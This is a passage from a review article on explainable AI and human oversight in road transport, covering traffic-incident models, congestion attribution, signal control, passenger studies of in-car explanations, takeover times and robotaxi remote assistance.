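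Wang and colleagues argue that these stages make the output easier to interpret and more reliable. They trained the model to write them by rewarding three things, each with its own weight $\lambda$:

$$R = \lambda_1 R_{\text{structure}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{terms}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{similarity}}.$$

The first reward requires the four stages to appear in the right order. The second is for using experts' vocabulary at each stage. The third measures how closely the analysis and decision resemble a set of reference answers, which includes experts' records.

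None of these rewards directly measures whether the report is true. A model could write "two vehicles, one lane blocked" in the correct section, using the correct terms, when three vehicles are blocking two lanes. The third reward encourages sensible responses, but it compares each response with the most similar answer in the whole reference set, so a good response to a different incident could earn a high reward.

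Wang and colleagues report that ExpressMind did better than existing models at detecting events and proposing safe responses. They measured this on a benchmark they created themselves, so an independent test with a motorway's own incident records would be more convincing.

### From an overlap to a violation

A model that writes fluent reports does not give an operator a list of facts to check. *Intelligent Traffic Monitoring with Hybrid AI* (Qasemi and Oltramari, 2022) tried to provide one with HANS, which connects neural networks to a knowledge graph of traffic. HANS uses the translate-and-reason approach, in which a network first turns the scene into symbols and the reasoning then works on those symbols.

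HANS uses ordinary vision software to detect vehicles and people and to estimate their speeds, paths and lanes. It stores the results as linked facts, such as "car 1 is in lane 3". It then adds facts the camera can't supply, such as road layouts from OpenStreetMap and general knowledge from a commonsense graph. It records start and end times for each event rather than each vehicle, so the same car can take part in several events, such as waiting at the line and then turning.

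Different programs can then search the graph. A rule can label a certain number of cars in a lane as a queue, which is easy to explain because the operator can count the cars. Another program finds similar scenes. A language model accepts requests in plain English. In one example, a search for a scene without cars found one with two bicycles.

General knowledge can also change the meaning of a scene. A car that stops beside a motorway has probably broken down or its driver has an emergency, so it may need a tow truck. But Qasemi and Oltramari point out that if a police car is parked right behind it, the driver has more likely been pulled over.

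Gilpin and Ilievski's example of a vehicle in a bike lane shows what such a graph would have to contain to support an accusation. The vision software reports an overlap between the vehicle and the lane. A rule for illegal stopping might then be

$$\text{violation}(v) \Leftarrow \text{overlap}(v, l) \land \text{bike lane}(l) \land \text{stopped}(v) \land \neg\,\text{exempt}(v),$$

where $v$ is the vehicle and $l$ is the lane. The map identifies the bike lane, and tracking over several frames shows whether the vehicle has stopped. Without that condition, the system would also accuse drivers who cross the lane to turn into a side street. The exemptions have to come from local law, and might include ambulances or vehicles that the police have directed there.

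Detectors usually draw a rectangle around a vehicle in the image. When the camera is on a pole, the rectangle around a tall van can cover a bike lane that the van's wheels never touch, so an overlap in the image doesn't prove that the van is in the lane. The system should instead compare the lane with the van's position on the ground.

The resulting explanation could read "stopped in the bike lane for 90 seconds, no exemption found", with a picture. The accused driver could dispute each part separately. Qasemi and Oltramari did not demonstrate this rule, but HANS has the components the rule would need.

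The HANS paper demonstrates the system on two days of video from one fixed camera at an intersection in Chesapeake, Virginia, showing example results and leaving extensive testing for later. The "human" in the system's full name, Human-Assisted Neuro-Symbolic Architecture, refers mainly to online workers, who first suggest useful concepts and later assess the system's conclusions. Experts can also try out rules through its interface. The paper contains no trial with traffic operators, who would have to act on the conclusions under time pressure.

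### Which sensors predicted the jam?

A congestion forecast raises a different question, because nobody can yet look at the jam and work out its cause. Forecasting models often treat a road network as a graph, with a point for each sensor and connections along the roads. In *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* (2018), Li, Yu and colleagues used speed data from 207 sensors on Los Angeles motorways. One hour of five-minute readings from these sensors contains

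$$207 \times 12 = 2{,}484$$

numbers, far too many for an operator to study. Attribution picks out the few that affected the forecast most.

One method, integrated gradients, comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017). It starts from a baseline, such as the normal speeds for that weekday and hour, and gradually changes the baseline into the actual readings. At each step, it measures how strongly the forecast responds to each reading. The contribution of sensor $j$ at time $t$ is

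$$A_{j,t} = (x_{j,t} - b_{j,t}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_{j,t}}\, d\alpha,$$

where $x$ stands for the actual readings, $b$ for the baseline, and $f$ for the forecast. The contributions add up to the difference between the forecast for the actual readings and the forecast for normal conditions.

Suppose that at 17:00 a model predicts a speed of 35 km/h at sensor A for 17:15. With normal readings it would have predicted 80 km/h. The 45 km/h difference might break down like this:

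| Readings | Contribution (km/h) |
|---|---|
| Sensor C, 6 km further along the road, since 16:55 | −30 |
| Sensor D, on a slip road, since 16:40 | −7 |
| Sensor A itself, since 16:50 | −5 |
| All others | −3 |

The operator would see that the forecast depends mostly on slow traffic at C, and could look at a camera there. She could also check whether the timing makes sense. The back of a jam typically moves against the traffic at 15 to 20 km/h. At 18 km/h, it would cover the 6 km from C to A in 20 minutes and arrive at 17:15.

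Plausible timing doesn't prove that the attribution is faithful, so an engineer should also set C's readings to normal and run the forecast again. If the prediction hardly changes, other sensors may carry the same information. The attribution also depends on the baseline. If the baseline were an empty road at night, ordinary rush-hour traffic would account for much of the predicted delay, and the unusual slowdown at C would stand out less.

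Attribution shows which sensor readings influenced a forecast, but not what caused those readings. If sensor C has broken and reports a speed of zero, the table will look much the same as after a real crash. The table would still help an operator, because she could check the camera, see free-flowing traffic and ignore the forecast. Neither Li and colleagues nor Sundararajan and colleagues tested this kind of explanation with traffic-centre staff.

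### Why crash-risk scores do not show causes

Crash models use measurements such as speed, traffic volume and weather to estimate how likely a crash is, or to detect one that has just happened. Researchers often explain these models with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. For example, if the estimated risk is unusually high, rain might account for half of the increase and uneven speeds for the rest.

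Parsa, Movahedi and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Safer Highways*, applied this method to data from Chicago expressways covering 244 accidents and 6,073 cases without one. Their model detected 79% of the accidents and raised a false alarm in 0.16% of the other cases. They give its overall accuracy as 99%, but a model that never reported an accident would reach 96%.

According to the Shapley values, one of the most important inputs was the difference between the speed five minutes before and five minutes after the accident. This explains an alert well, because an operator who asks why the system reported a crash can learn that traffic suddenly slowed down. But the slowdown is mostly a result of the crash, so a city planner who used the same value to explain what causes crashes would mistake an effect for a cause.

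Inputs measured before a crash can also be misleading. Suppose a city puts warning signs on its most dangerous bends. A model may then predict more crashes where there are signs, which gives the signs a positive Shapley value. That value correctly describes how the model uses the signs, but removing them could make the bends more dangerous. To find out how the signs affect crashes, the city would have to compare similar bends with and without them, ideally after choosing at random which bends get signs first.

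### Readable and neural signal control

An engineer can calculate traditional signal timings by hand. Webster's method, from 1958, sets the length of a full signal cycle in seconds as

$$C = \frac{1.5L + 5}{1 - Y},$$

where $L$ is the time lost in each cycle while traffic starts and clears, and $Y$ measures how close the intersection is to its capacity. With $L = 10$ and $Y = 0.75$, the cycle lasts 80 seconds. If traffic falls and $Y$ drops to 0.6, it lasts 50 seconds. A driver who asks why the red light is so long at rush hour can get a complete answer from this formula.

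Max-pressure control, a newer rule, responds to queues as they form. In its simplest form, it takes the number of cars waiting in each direction, subtracts the number queuing beyond the intersection, and gives the green light to the direction with the highest result, called the pressure. If 12 cars are waiting to go north and 9 are queuing on the road ahead, the pressure is 3. If 8 are waiting to go east and 1 is queuing ahead, the pressure is 7, so the eastbound cars get the green light. The explanation for the northbound drivers is that they had little room ahead.

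A neural controller can use more measurements at once, but it doesn't provide a formula that an engineer can read. The argument for using one is that it shortens delay, the extra travel time compared with a clear road. In *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy*, Ault, Hanna and Sharon (2020) tested in simulation how much delay a readable policy adds. They limited the controller to polynomials, so that an engineer could see how much each measurement counted, and used reinforcement learning to set the coefficients. They found that such a policy could be as effective as a deep neural network. It reduced delay by up to 19.4% compared with the common type of controller that responds to waiting vehicles.

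The two kinds of policy may differ more across a whole city, where each light affects the next. But given this result, a company that sells a neural controller should have to show that it beats a well-tuned readable controller, not just the city's old timings.

### Assistants that list their steps

In *TrafficGPT*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2023) combined ChatGPT with a set of traffic tools, including Webster's method. A user types a request, and the language model selects the tools and their order. To produce a map of current congestion, for example, it first calls a tool that returns the time, then one that draws the map. After each step, it checks whether the task is complete.

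The program's list of steps explains its answer. If the map looks wrong, an operator can check which tool produced it and for which hour. The list is faithful as long as it comes from the software's record of the tools it ran. The model also writes "thoughts" about why it chose each tool, but these can be unfaithful, like a driving model's reasoning trace.

The list also does not show what happens inside each tool. An engineer can repeat the calculation in Webster's method, but if the model picks a neural signal controller, the list shows only that the model used one.

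A program can also help explain its results by asking for missing details. In one example, a user asked for better signal timings without naming an intersection, and the program asked which one. The user could learn from the question that the result depends on the intersection. In another example, a user asked for a congestion map without giving a time, and the program filled in a default that the user later corrected. Defaults are convenient, but an operator who doesn't notice one could act on a map of the wrong hour. The program should ask for any missing details before it carries out an instruction that changes real traffic lights.

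Zhang, Fu and colleagues rely on written instructions to stop the model from inventing tools or data. Such instructions make errors less likely but can't rule them out. A separate program could do more by rejecting any tool name that does not exist and any number that did not come from a tool.

The study demonstrated the assistant with sample conversations, using about 1.8 million synthetic car trips and a simulated road network. In the longest conversation, the assistant recommended new timings for three intersections, later found that only two had changed, and revised its advice after checking the simulation. The study did not measure how often the assistant chose the right tool or whether operators made better decisions with it.

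### Use in traffic centres

There is little evidence from working traffic centres. Englund, Aksoy and colleagues (2021), in *AI perspectives in Smart Cities and Communities to enable road vehicle automation*, argue that operators find it hard to trust a system that can't explain its conclusions. This is reasonable, but it is a remark in a review, not a trial result. It also doesn't show that more trust would be good, since an operator is right to distrust a video model that gets half the causes wrong.

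Some centres have used predictions in daily work. In a pilot in Las Vegas, the software company Waycare and local agencies used crash-risk predictions to decide where to place patrol cars and warning signs. They reported 17% fewer crashes on a stretch of Interstate 15, but this is their own figure, and it combines the effects of the predictions, the patrols and the signs. The patrols might have achieved the same result if the software had given a location without a reason.

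## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Explanations can help drivers and passengers, but a passenger may like an explanation without understanding the car any better, and a driver may trust the car more without driving more safely. Most of the experiments below asked people how they felt, and only a few measured how well they performed.

### What people ask for

Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *What's Happening*, surveyed 30 people who had ridden in automated cars or knew a good deal about them. Twenty-one felt uneasy when they couldn't understand what such a car was doing, and 27 expected to trust it more if it explained its actions. However, the survey asked whether an explanation of why the car was steering or slowing down would increase their trust, and that wording encourages people to say yes. They may also have predicted their own reactions wrongly.

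The researchers then built a system that shows passengers a map, a bird's-eye view and written explanations, and uses GPT-4 to explain the car's actions aloud. They report that it raised trust by an average of more than 8% across three situations, and by about 30% in ordinary driving. The other two situations were poor visibility and emergency braking. If people trusted the car about equally in all three beforehand, the average change in the other two was roughly

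$$\frac{3 \times 8 - 30}{2} = -3\%.$$

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that trust rose in all three. It also suggests that the system helped least where people most want an explanation. In a study described in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024), people agreed that near-crashes and emergencies call for explanations but saw less need for them in ordinary driving.

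Explanations do not always raise trust, however, and in Omeiza's online study they did not raise it in any group.

*A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) is based on interviews with 18 people in China who had used a robotaxi in the previous six months, and on 22 rides the researchers took themselves. Passengers wanted the car to explain its behaviour. They also wanted support in an emergency, because they didn't know what to do in one, as well as entertainment and a choice of driving style. They liked seeing the exact route and paying a predictable fare, but complained of gaps in the information about timing, operation and cost.

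Passengers needed to know some things unrelated to driving decisions. For example, some wrongly assumed that the cabin camera worked only during calls and did not record them. Passengers also do not always want more talk. One liked robotaxis because he could choose whether to talk to the car's AI, whereas he felt obliged to be polite to a chatty human driver.

The 18 passengers were all under 30, and 16 of them had used the same service, Baidu's Apollo Go. Interviews like these show what passengers ask for, but not how common each request is. They also leave out people who have refused to ride in a robotaxi, and those people may most need a reassuring explanation.

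### What the car is doing, or why

In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo, Kwac and colleagues measured how people drove as well as how they felt. Sixty-four people drove a simulated car that sometimes braked automatically. Just before it braked, the car announced what it was about to do ("The car is braking"), the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), both, or neither.

Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better, and drivers preferred this message. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. A manufacturer that chose the message drivers preferred would therefore not have chosen the safest one. Omeiza also found a difference between the explanations people liked and those that helped them most.

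A likely reason for the difference is that a driver can feel the car braking without being told, whereas "Obstacle ahead" directs his attention to the road, where he still has to steer. Hearing both messages takes longer and demands more attention, which could explain the negative feelings. A robotaxi passenger doesn't steer, so she would not get the safety benefit, but hearing both messages might still irritate her.

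Explanations can also teach people to drive. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, Kaufman (2025) tested an AI coach for racing drivers in a moving simulator and compared people's driving before and after the coaching. The coach gave some groups only instructions and others the reasons as well, either by voice or with a racing line projected on the track. Kaufman concludes that the content and form of the explanations should suit the task and how much a learner can take in. However, someone supervising a car in traffic may have to act at once, without the time a learner has to think about a reason before driving again.

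### Before the manoeuvre, afterwards or not at all

In *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), Du, Haspiel and colleagues tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a driving simulator. Each person experienced a car that explained its actions beforehand, one that explained them afterwards, one that gave no explanation, and one that explained an action and then let the driver approve or reject it. People trusted and preferred the car more when it explained itself beforehand, but their anxiety and mental workload did not differ.

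A passenger who hears "slowing for a pedestrian" before the car brakes can look up and see the pedestrian, and the braking doesn't surprise her. An explanation that comes afterwards can still improve understanding. In *Why Do I Have to Drive Now?*, Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018) had a simulated car explain its requests to take over only after the driver had done so. Drivers who received these explanations felt they understood the requests better, but they did not trust the car more.

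A car that explains everything in advance would talk almost constantly in a busy city. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) therefore compared two voice assistants in a virtual-reality robotaxi. One spoke immediately about every event. The other spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, according to a fixed plan based on the event and what the passenger was doing. All 41 participants rode with both assistants and gave a rating from 1 to 7 after each event. The table shows the rating for the assistant that always spoke, then the rating for the selective one.

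| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective assistant | Appropriate | Interrupting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.66, 4.46 | 3.68, 1.49 | 4.71, 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 4.37, 4.61 | 3.90, 1.63 | 3.85, 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Spoke at once | 6.05, 6.07 | 1.90, 2.46 | 5.88, 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Waited | 4.17, 5.20 | 4.02, 2.56 | 3.98, 4.22 |
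| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Waited | 4.05, 5.00 | 4.34, 2.51 | 5.10, 4.78 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 3.68, 5.20 | 4.39, 2.20 | 3.56, 2.44 |

Delaying the messages worked best. Passengers found delayed messages more appropriate and less interrupting, with no clear loss of usefulness. They also found silence less interrupting, but they missed the information. Even when they were watching the road and could see the pedestrian, they rated silence no more appropriate than speech. Average trust was practically the same for both assistants, at 4.95 and 4.96.

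For the emergency vehicle, both assistants played the same recording at the same moment, yet passengers rated the selective one as more interrupting by 0.56 points. This could be chance, or a single message may stand out more in a quiet ride. Differences of about half a point elsewhere therefore deserve some caution, but the other differences in interruption are much larger, between about 1.5 and 2.3 points.

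Some passengers used the voice to check that the car had noticed an event, and one of them trusted the silent decisions least. People who already trusted automated cars were much more favourable to the selective assistant, with a correlation of 0.79 between their initial trust and how much more appropriate they found it. A single setting for everyone would therefore annoy some passengers or worry others. As a compromise, one participant suggested that the car briefly acknowledge the event and adapt the detail to the event's urgency and to what the passenger is doing.

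Hamid and colleagues also measured passengers' pupils as they watched the road, and found that they widened more when the assistant was silent. The researchers interpret this as a sign that passengers were still responding to the scene. It could also mean that passengers had to work harder to understand what was happening, or were worried, since pupils can widen for any of these reasons. The study tried only one alternative for each event, so it can't show whether a delayed message about the pedestrian would have been better than silence.

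Passengers can choose when to look at a screen. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested visual explanations in real vehicles, using mixed reality to add them to the passenger's view. Showing what the car had detected improved trust, perceived safety and awareness of the surroundings without adding mental effort, even when the display gave no reasons for the car's actions. For example, if the car waits at a green light for a pedestrian, the passenger may only need to see the pedestrian marked on the display.

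### When the explanation is wrong

A mistake in an explanation can make people doubt the driving too. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated videos of a car driving correctly through difficult situations. Each person watched nine situations in three versions, with identical driving but different explanations. The first version gave an accurate explanation, for example that the car was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. The second gave the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. The third also got the action wrong, stating that the car was merging right when it was braking.

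| Measure | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rather rely on the car than drive | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

People disliked wrong explanations, and their confidence in the driving also fell by almost half, although they had watched the car drive equally well each time. Afterwards, they rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important to their decisions than the car's driving ability. The experiment may have encouraged this, because only the explanations changed between versions.

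These people may have been reacting reasonably. If a car's explanations and its driving depend on the same information, calling a pedestrian a cyclist is a sign of faulty perception, and the passenger is right to worry. The driving may be fine if it depends on different information, but the passenger usually has no way to know whether it does.

Some of the wrong descriptions were of actions that would have led to a crash if the car had taken them. These lowered satisfaction and confidence by nearly half a point more than harmless errors did, but had no clear effect on whether people would rely on the car. People were less willing to rely on it in situations they considered dangerous, and more willing in those they considered difficult. But the danger and difficulty ratings were closely related, so it is hard to separate their effects.

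Participants' general trust in automated cars did not change during the study, but afterwards they felt they understood such cars' decisions less well. The errors seem to have affected their opinion of the particular ride more than their opinion of the technology.

Every participant in the study received explanations, so it shows that accurate explanations are better than wrong ones, but not that they are better than none. Participants also watched the same scene three times, which makes errors easy to spot. Kaufman and colleagues cite research in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. A passenger who looks up from her phone too late to see the pedestrian could easily believe an explanation that wrongly mentions a cyclist.

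### What vague explanations hide

A company could avoid obvious mistakes by making its explanations vague. A car that announces "vehicle ahead" will be right whether the vehicle is a van or a bus. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) compared vague and specific explanations with 39 people in a virtual-reality simulator. Each person took three rides of about four to five minutes. On one, the car used only general terms, such as "road user" for a pedestrian and "traffic sign" for a traffic light of any colour. On the other two, it used specific terms, and 1 of 22 explanations was wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. None of the errors affected the driving.

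Passengers rated their feelings from 1 to 7. They could also press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Measure | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Average button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Frequent errors clearly made people more anxious, but vagueness by itself made little difference. The ratings of how safe people felt, 4.89 and 4.93, are practically equal, and the researchers found no significant difference between them. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that vague explanations led people to feel less safe.

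Vague explanations are risky because they can stay the same when the car makes a mistake. A car could say "Stopping because of the traffic sign" whether it has recognised a red light or mistaken it for something else. If the car had misidentified half of what it detected, passengers would have heard the same words and probably felt just as calm. Vague explanations may keep passengers comfortable, but they give no evidence that the car is working properly.

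The argument for telling passengers less is that many of the car's errors don't matter. Mistaking a van for a bus rarely changes what the car should do, and a passenger can't correct it anyway. One participant felt unable to look at the buildings because he wanted to make sure the car was making the right decisions, and much of the point of a driverless ride is not having to do that. But the errors in this study were harmless only because the researchers designed them to be. Passengers would have good reason to be anxious in a real car that got half its descriptions wrong.

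Even if passengers hear only vague messages, the company's staff should receive the exact classifications, including the errors. Omeiza and colleagues note that these details could help developers improve accuracy and remote operators recognise when to step in.

The researchers also tracked passengers' eyes to test whether anxious passengers looked in different places, and found no significant link. They compared passengers' gaze with that of one researcher who already knew what would happen on each ride, so this result is weak evidence that anxiety doesn't affect attention.

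### Trust that matches performance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a person does, such as letting the car handle a situation without intervening. Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, describe trust as calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do. A driver with calibrated trust relies on the car more when it is right and less when it is wrong. The difference between the two is a simple measure of calibration:

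$$C = P(\text{rely} \mid \text{system right}) - P(\text{rely} \mid \text{system wrong}).$$

Suppose a driver supervises an assistance system through 1,000 difficult situations. The system handles 980 correctly and 20 incorrectly. The table compares three invented cases.

| | No explanation | Reassuring explanation | Revealing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the system when it is right | 80% | 90% | 90% |
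| Relies on the system when it is wrong | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| Needless interventions | 196 | 98 | 98 |
| Errors he fails to correct | 16 | 18 | 8 |
| Calibration, $C$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The reassuring explanation raises reliance equally in both kinds of situation. The driver now responds correctly in 884 situations instead of 788, so a simple test would count it as a success. But he also misses two more errors. The explanation does more harm than good if one missed error is worse than

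$$\frac{98}{2} = 49$$

needless interventions. Touching the brake needlessly usually costs a moment's delay, whereas a missed error can kill someone, so the explanation probably does harm.

The revealing explanation helps the driver recognise when the system is wrong. With it, he relies on the system in 89% of situations overall, compared with 90% with the reassuring explanation. An experiment that measured only average reliance would show little difference between the two, and so might a questionnaire about trust.

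People do adjust their trust after an obvious failure. Avetisyan and colleagues had 70 people watch recordings of real automated drives, one with errors and one without. In the faulty drive, the car failed to get through roadworks, received wrong guidance from remote staff, and gave no clear explanation when it stopped driving itself. Before watching, some participants saw a video about the risks of automated cars, some saw one about the safety benefits, and the rest received no risk information. The car's performance affected their trust, but how risky they considered automated cars did not significantly predict it. A supervising driver needs to become more cautious before such a failure, so an explanation has to reveal the system's limits in advance.

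Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs*, tested a display designed to do this. In a simulator study with 59 drivers, the display showed some of them how well the car could drive itself in snow. These drivers trusted the system less than the others did, but took control faster when they had to. They also spent more time looking away from the road, apparently because the display let them judge when it was safe. The display would have counted as a failure if judged only by whether it increased trust, although it improved what drivers did. Omeiza and colleagues describe a similar display, at the edge of the driver's vision, that conveyed the car's uncertainty, reduced workload and improved takeovers.

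In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct. By contrast, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in a series of maze tasks with 731 people, explanations led people to follow wrong advice less often when the task was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. A driver can easily check a mark around a pedestrian on a screen against the view through the windscreen, but can't easily check a fluent sentence about the car's general caution.

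### From the simulator to the road

Simulators and videos are well suited to comparing two versions of an explanation because they let researchers change one thing at a time. Researchers can show 232 people the same pedestrian at the same moment, which is impossible on a real street. They can also make a car describe its surroundings wrongly, which no ethics board would allow in real traffic.

They are less suited to predicting what people will do in a real car. People in a simulator can't be injured, which may make them braver or less attentive. The reliance figures in *What Did My Car Say?* come from asking people after a 20-second video whether they would rather rely on the car or drive themselves, and choosing to take control had no consequences. In Omeiza and colleagues' simulator, passengers could not take over.

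Most of these rides were also short and new to the people taking them. In *When2Talk*, 33 of the 41 participants had no experience of automated vehicles. A message that reassures someone on her first ride may irritate her by the hundredth. One robotaxi passenger whom Deng and He interviewed had already taken more than 100 rides. A company could study this by randomly assigning regular customers to different explanations for several months and recording how often they call for help, change the settings or stop using the service.

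The participants were also mostly young, with an average age of 23.6 in *What Did My Car Say?* and 26.3 in *When2Talk*. Older passengers, and people with poor hearing or eyesight, could react differently to a spoken message or a small screen. In the survey by Luo and colleagues, a participant with impaired hearing wanted visual alerts, a preference that a group average would not show.

### Testing explanations with traffic-centre operators

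Results from studies of drivers and passengers don't transfer easily to a traffic centre. A passenger experiences one car's decision at a time and can often check it by looking out of the window. An operator may handle many alerts in a shift and has to decide which to check. An explanation that only reassures her could lead her to act on more false alerts.

A useful experiment would give working operators recorded incidents and false alarms, with and without explanations, and measure what they do and how long it takes. The false alarms are the hard part. Suppose explanations reduce the share of false alarms that operators act on from 80% to 60%. A common rule of thumb for the number of false alarms needed in each condition is

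$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.2^2} = 84,$$

where $p$ is the average of the two shares and $d$ is the difference between them. With this many, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, if the decisions were independent. Decisions by the same operator are not fully independent, so the real number would be higher.

If only 5% of alerts were false, each condition would need about 1,700 alerts to include 84 false ones. Researchers would probably add false alerts to shorten the experiment, but operators who notice that many alerts are false will become more suspicious than they are at work. To check for this, researchers could follow the experiment with a longer trial in the traffic centre, with the normal share of false alerts.

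## How can people direct these systems while they are running?

A driver who learns that his car has not detected a pedestrian and a traffic operator who recognises a false alert both need a way to act. The driver can brake, but a robotaxi passenger, police officer or operator usually has to give an instruction and wait for software or another person to carry it out.

### Taking over the driving

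A supervising driver can change the car's speed and direction at any moment with the pedals and steering wheel. At Level 2, the driver must notice on their own when to intervene, but at Level 3, they may be reading when the car signals them to take over.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people took over a simulated self-driving car at 70 mph (113 km/h) when nothing dangerous was happening. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.5 seconds for people with nothing else to do and 6 seconds for people who were reading. At that speed, a car travels about 190 metres in 6 seconds and more than 800 metres in 26 seconds.

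Drivers take over faster when the situation is urgent. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combines 129 studies, reports a mean take-over time of about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels 85 metres. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took longer. Because a car has to allow for slow drivers as well as average ones, UN Regulation No. 157 normally gives drivers at least ten seconds after a take-over request before the car starts to stop by itself. At 64 km/h, the top speed of the former Mercedes-Benz feature, a car travels 178 metres in that time.

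Ten seconds' warning gives the driver enough time to take over for something the car can foresee, such as the end of the motorway. But if a load falls off a lorry 80 metres ahead, the car would reach it in 4.5 seconds, so a Level 3 car has to deal with sudden hazards itself. In a Level 2 car, the driver may get no warning if the software has failed to detect the hazard.

### Advice from a remote assistant

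A robotaxi has no supervising driver, so company staff help from an office when its software can't work out how to proceed. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they do this. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information and advice, and that a truck follows the advice only if it can do so safely. A truck pulls off the road if nobody answers its request.

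Other companies describe slightly different roles. Zoox's staff can view what the car has detected and what it plans to do, and may suggest a path. May Mobility's staff can also approve manoeuvres that the car proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour. Waymo's staff do tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle, and a senior team in the United States deals with collisions and the police. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

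Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars continuously. When a car sends a request, an available assistant answers it, usually within seconds, and then returns to a pool. This saves a lot of labour, but it means nobody can step in when a car makes a mistake that its own software hasn't recognised.

About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice not control*. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, but Waymo's figures set an upper limit. Its cars provide about 400,000 rides a week, so the time available per ride is at most

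$$\frac{70 \times 168 \times 3600}{400{,}000} \approx 106 \text{ seconds}.$$

The real figure must be lower, because assistants also take breaks and wait for requests. Waymo also wrote in its letter to Markey that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

Cars can need far more help in an emergency than in an ordinary week. During a power cut in December 2025, robotaxis blocked streets in San Francisco, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco*. Waymo attributed part of the problem to a surge of requests from cars at unlit traffic lights. If 1,000 cars need help at once and each answer takes 20 seconds, 70 assistants need almost five minutes to answer them all. A company therefore has to staff for the worst hour or build cars that can get out of the way without help.

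#### How much the delay matters

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares companies by how long a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote assistant. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

| Company | Usual delay, one way | Longest delay given |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | – |
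| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

Waymo's connection to the Philippines adds a tenth of a second of delay, in which a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres. Markey's office treats this as a safety risk, but a remote assistant takes far longer than that to look at the scene and answer. Delay matters much more if the remote person is steering. The office's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla allows its staff to drive remotely, so its delay is the most important missing figure.

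#### When the advice is wrong

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt. This is the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

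Neither the lack of a US driving licence nor a slow connection seems likely to explain what happened, though Markey's office raises both possibilities. The assistant was in Michigan, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a picture that was a fraction of a second old would have shown them too.

The incident reveals a limit to the companies' main assurance, that a car will reject dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. It is much harder to reject an answer about the very thing its software was unsure of. Suppose the software gives a 50% chance that the bus's signals are active, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

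$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.01}{0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.99} = 1\%.$$

That chance is still too high if passing a loading school bus is 1,000 times worse than waiting needlessly, because the car should then go only when the chance is below about 0.1%. A second assistant who also answered "No" would reduce the chance to about 0.01% if the two assistants' errors were independent. But two people looking at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake, so it might be safer for the car to wait until the bus leaves.

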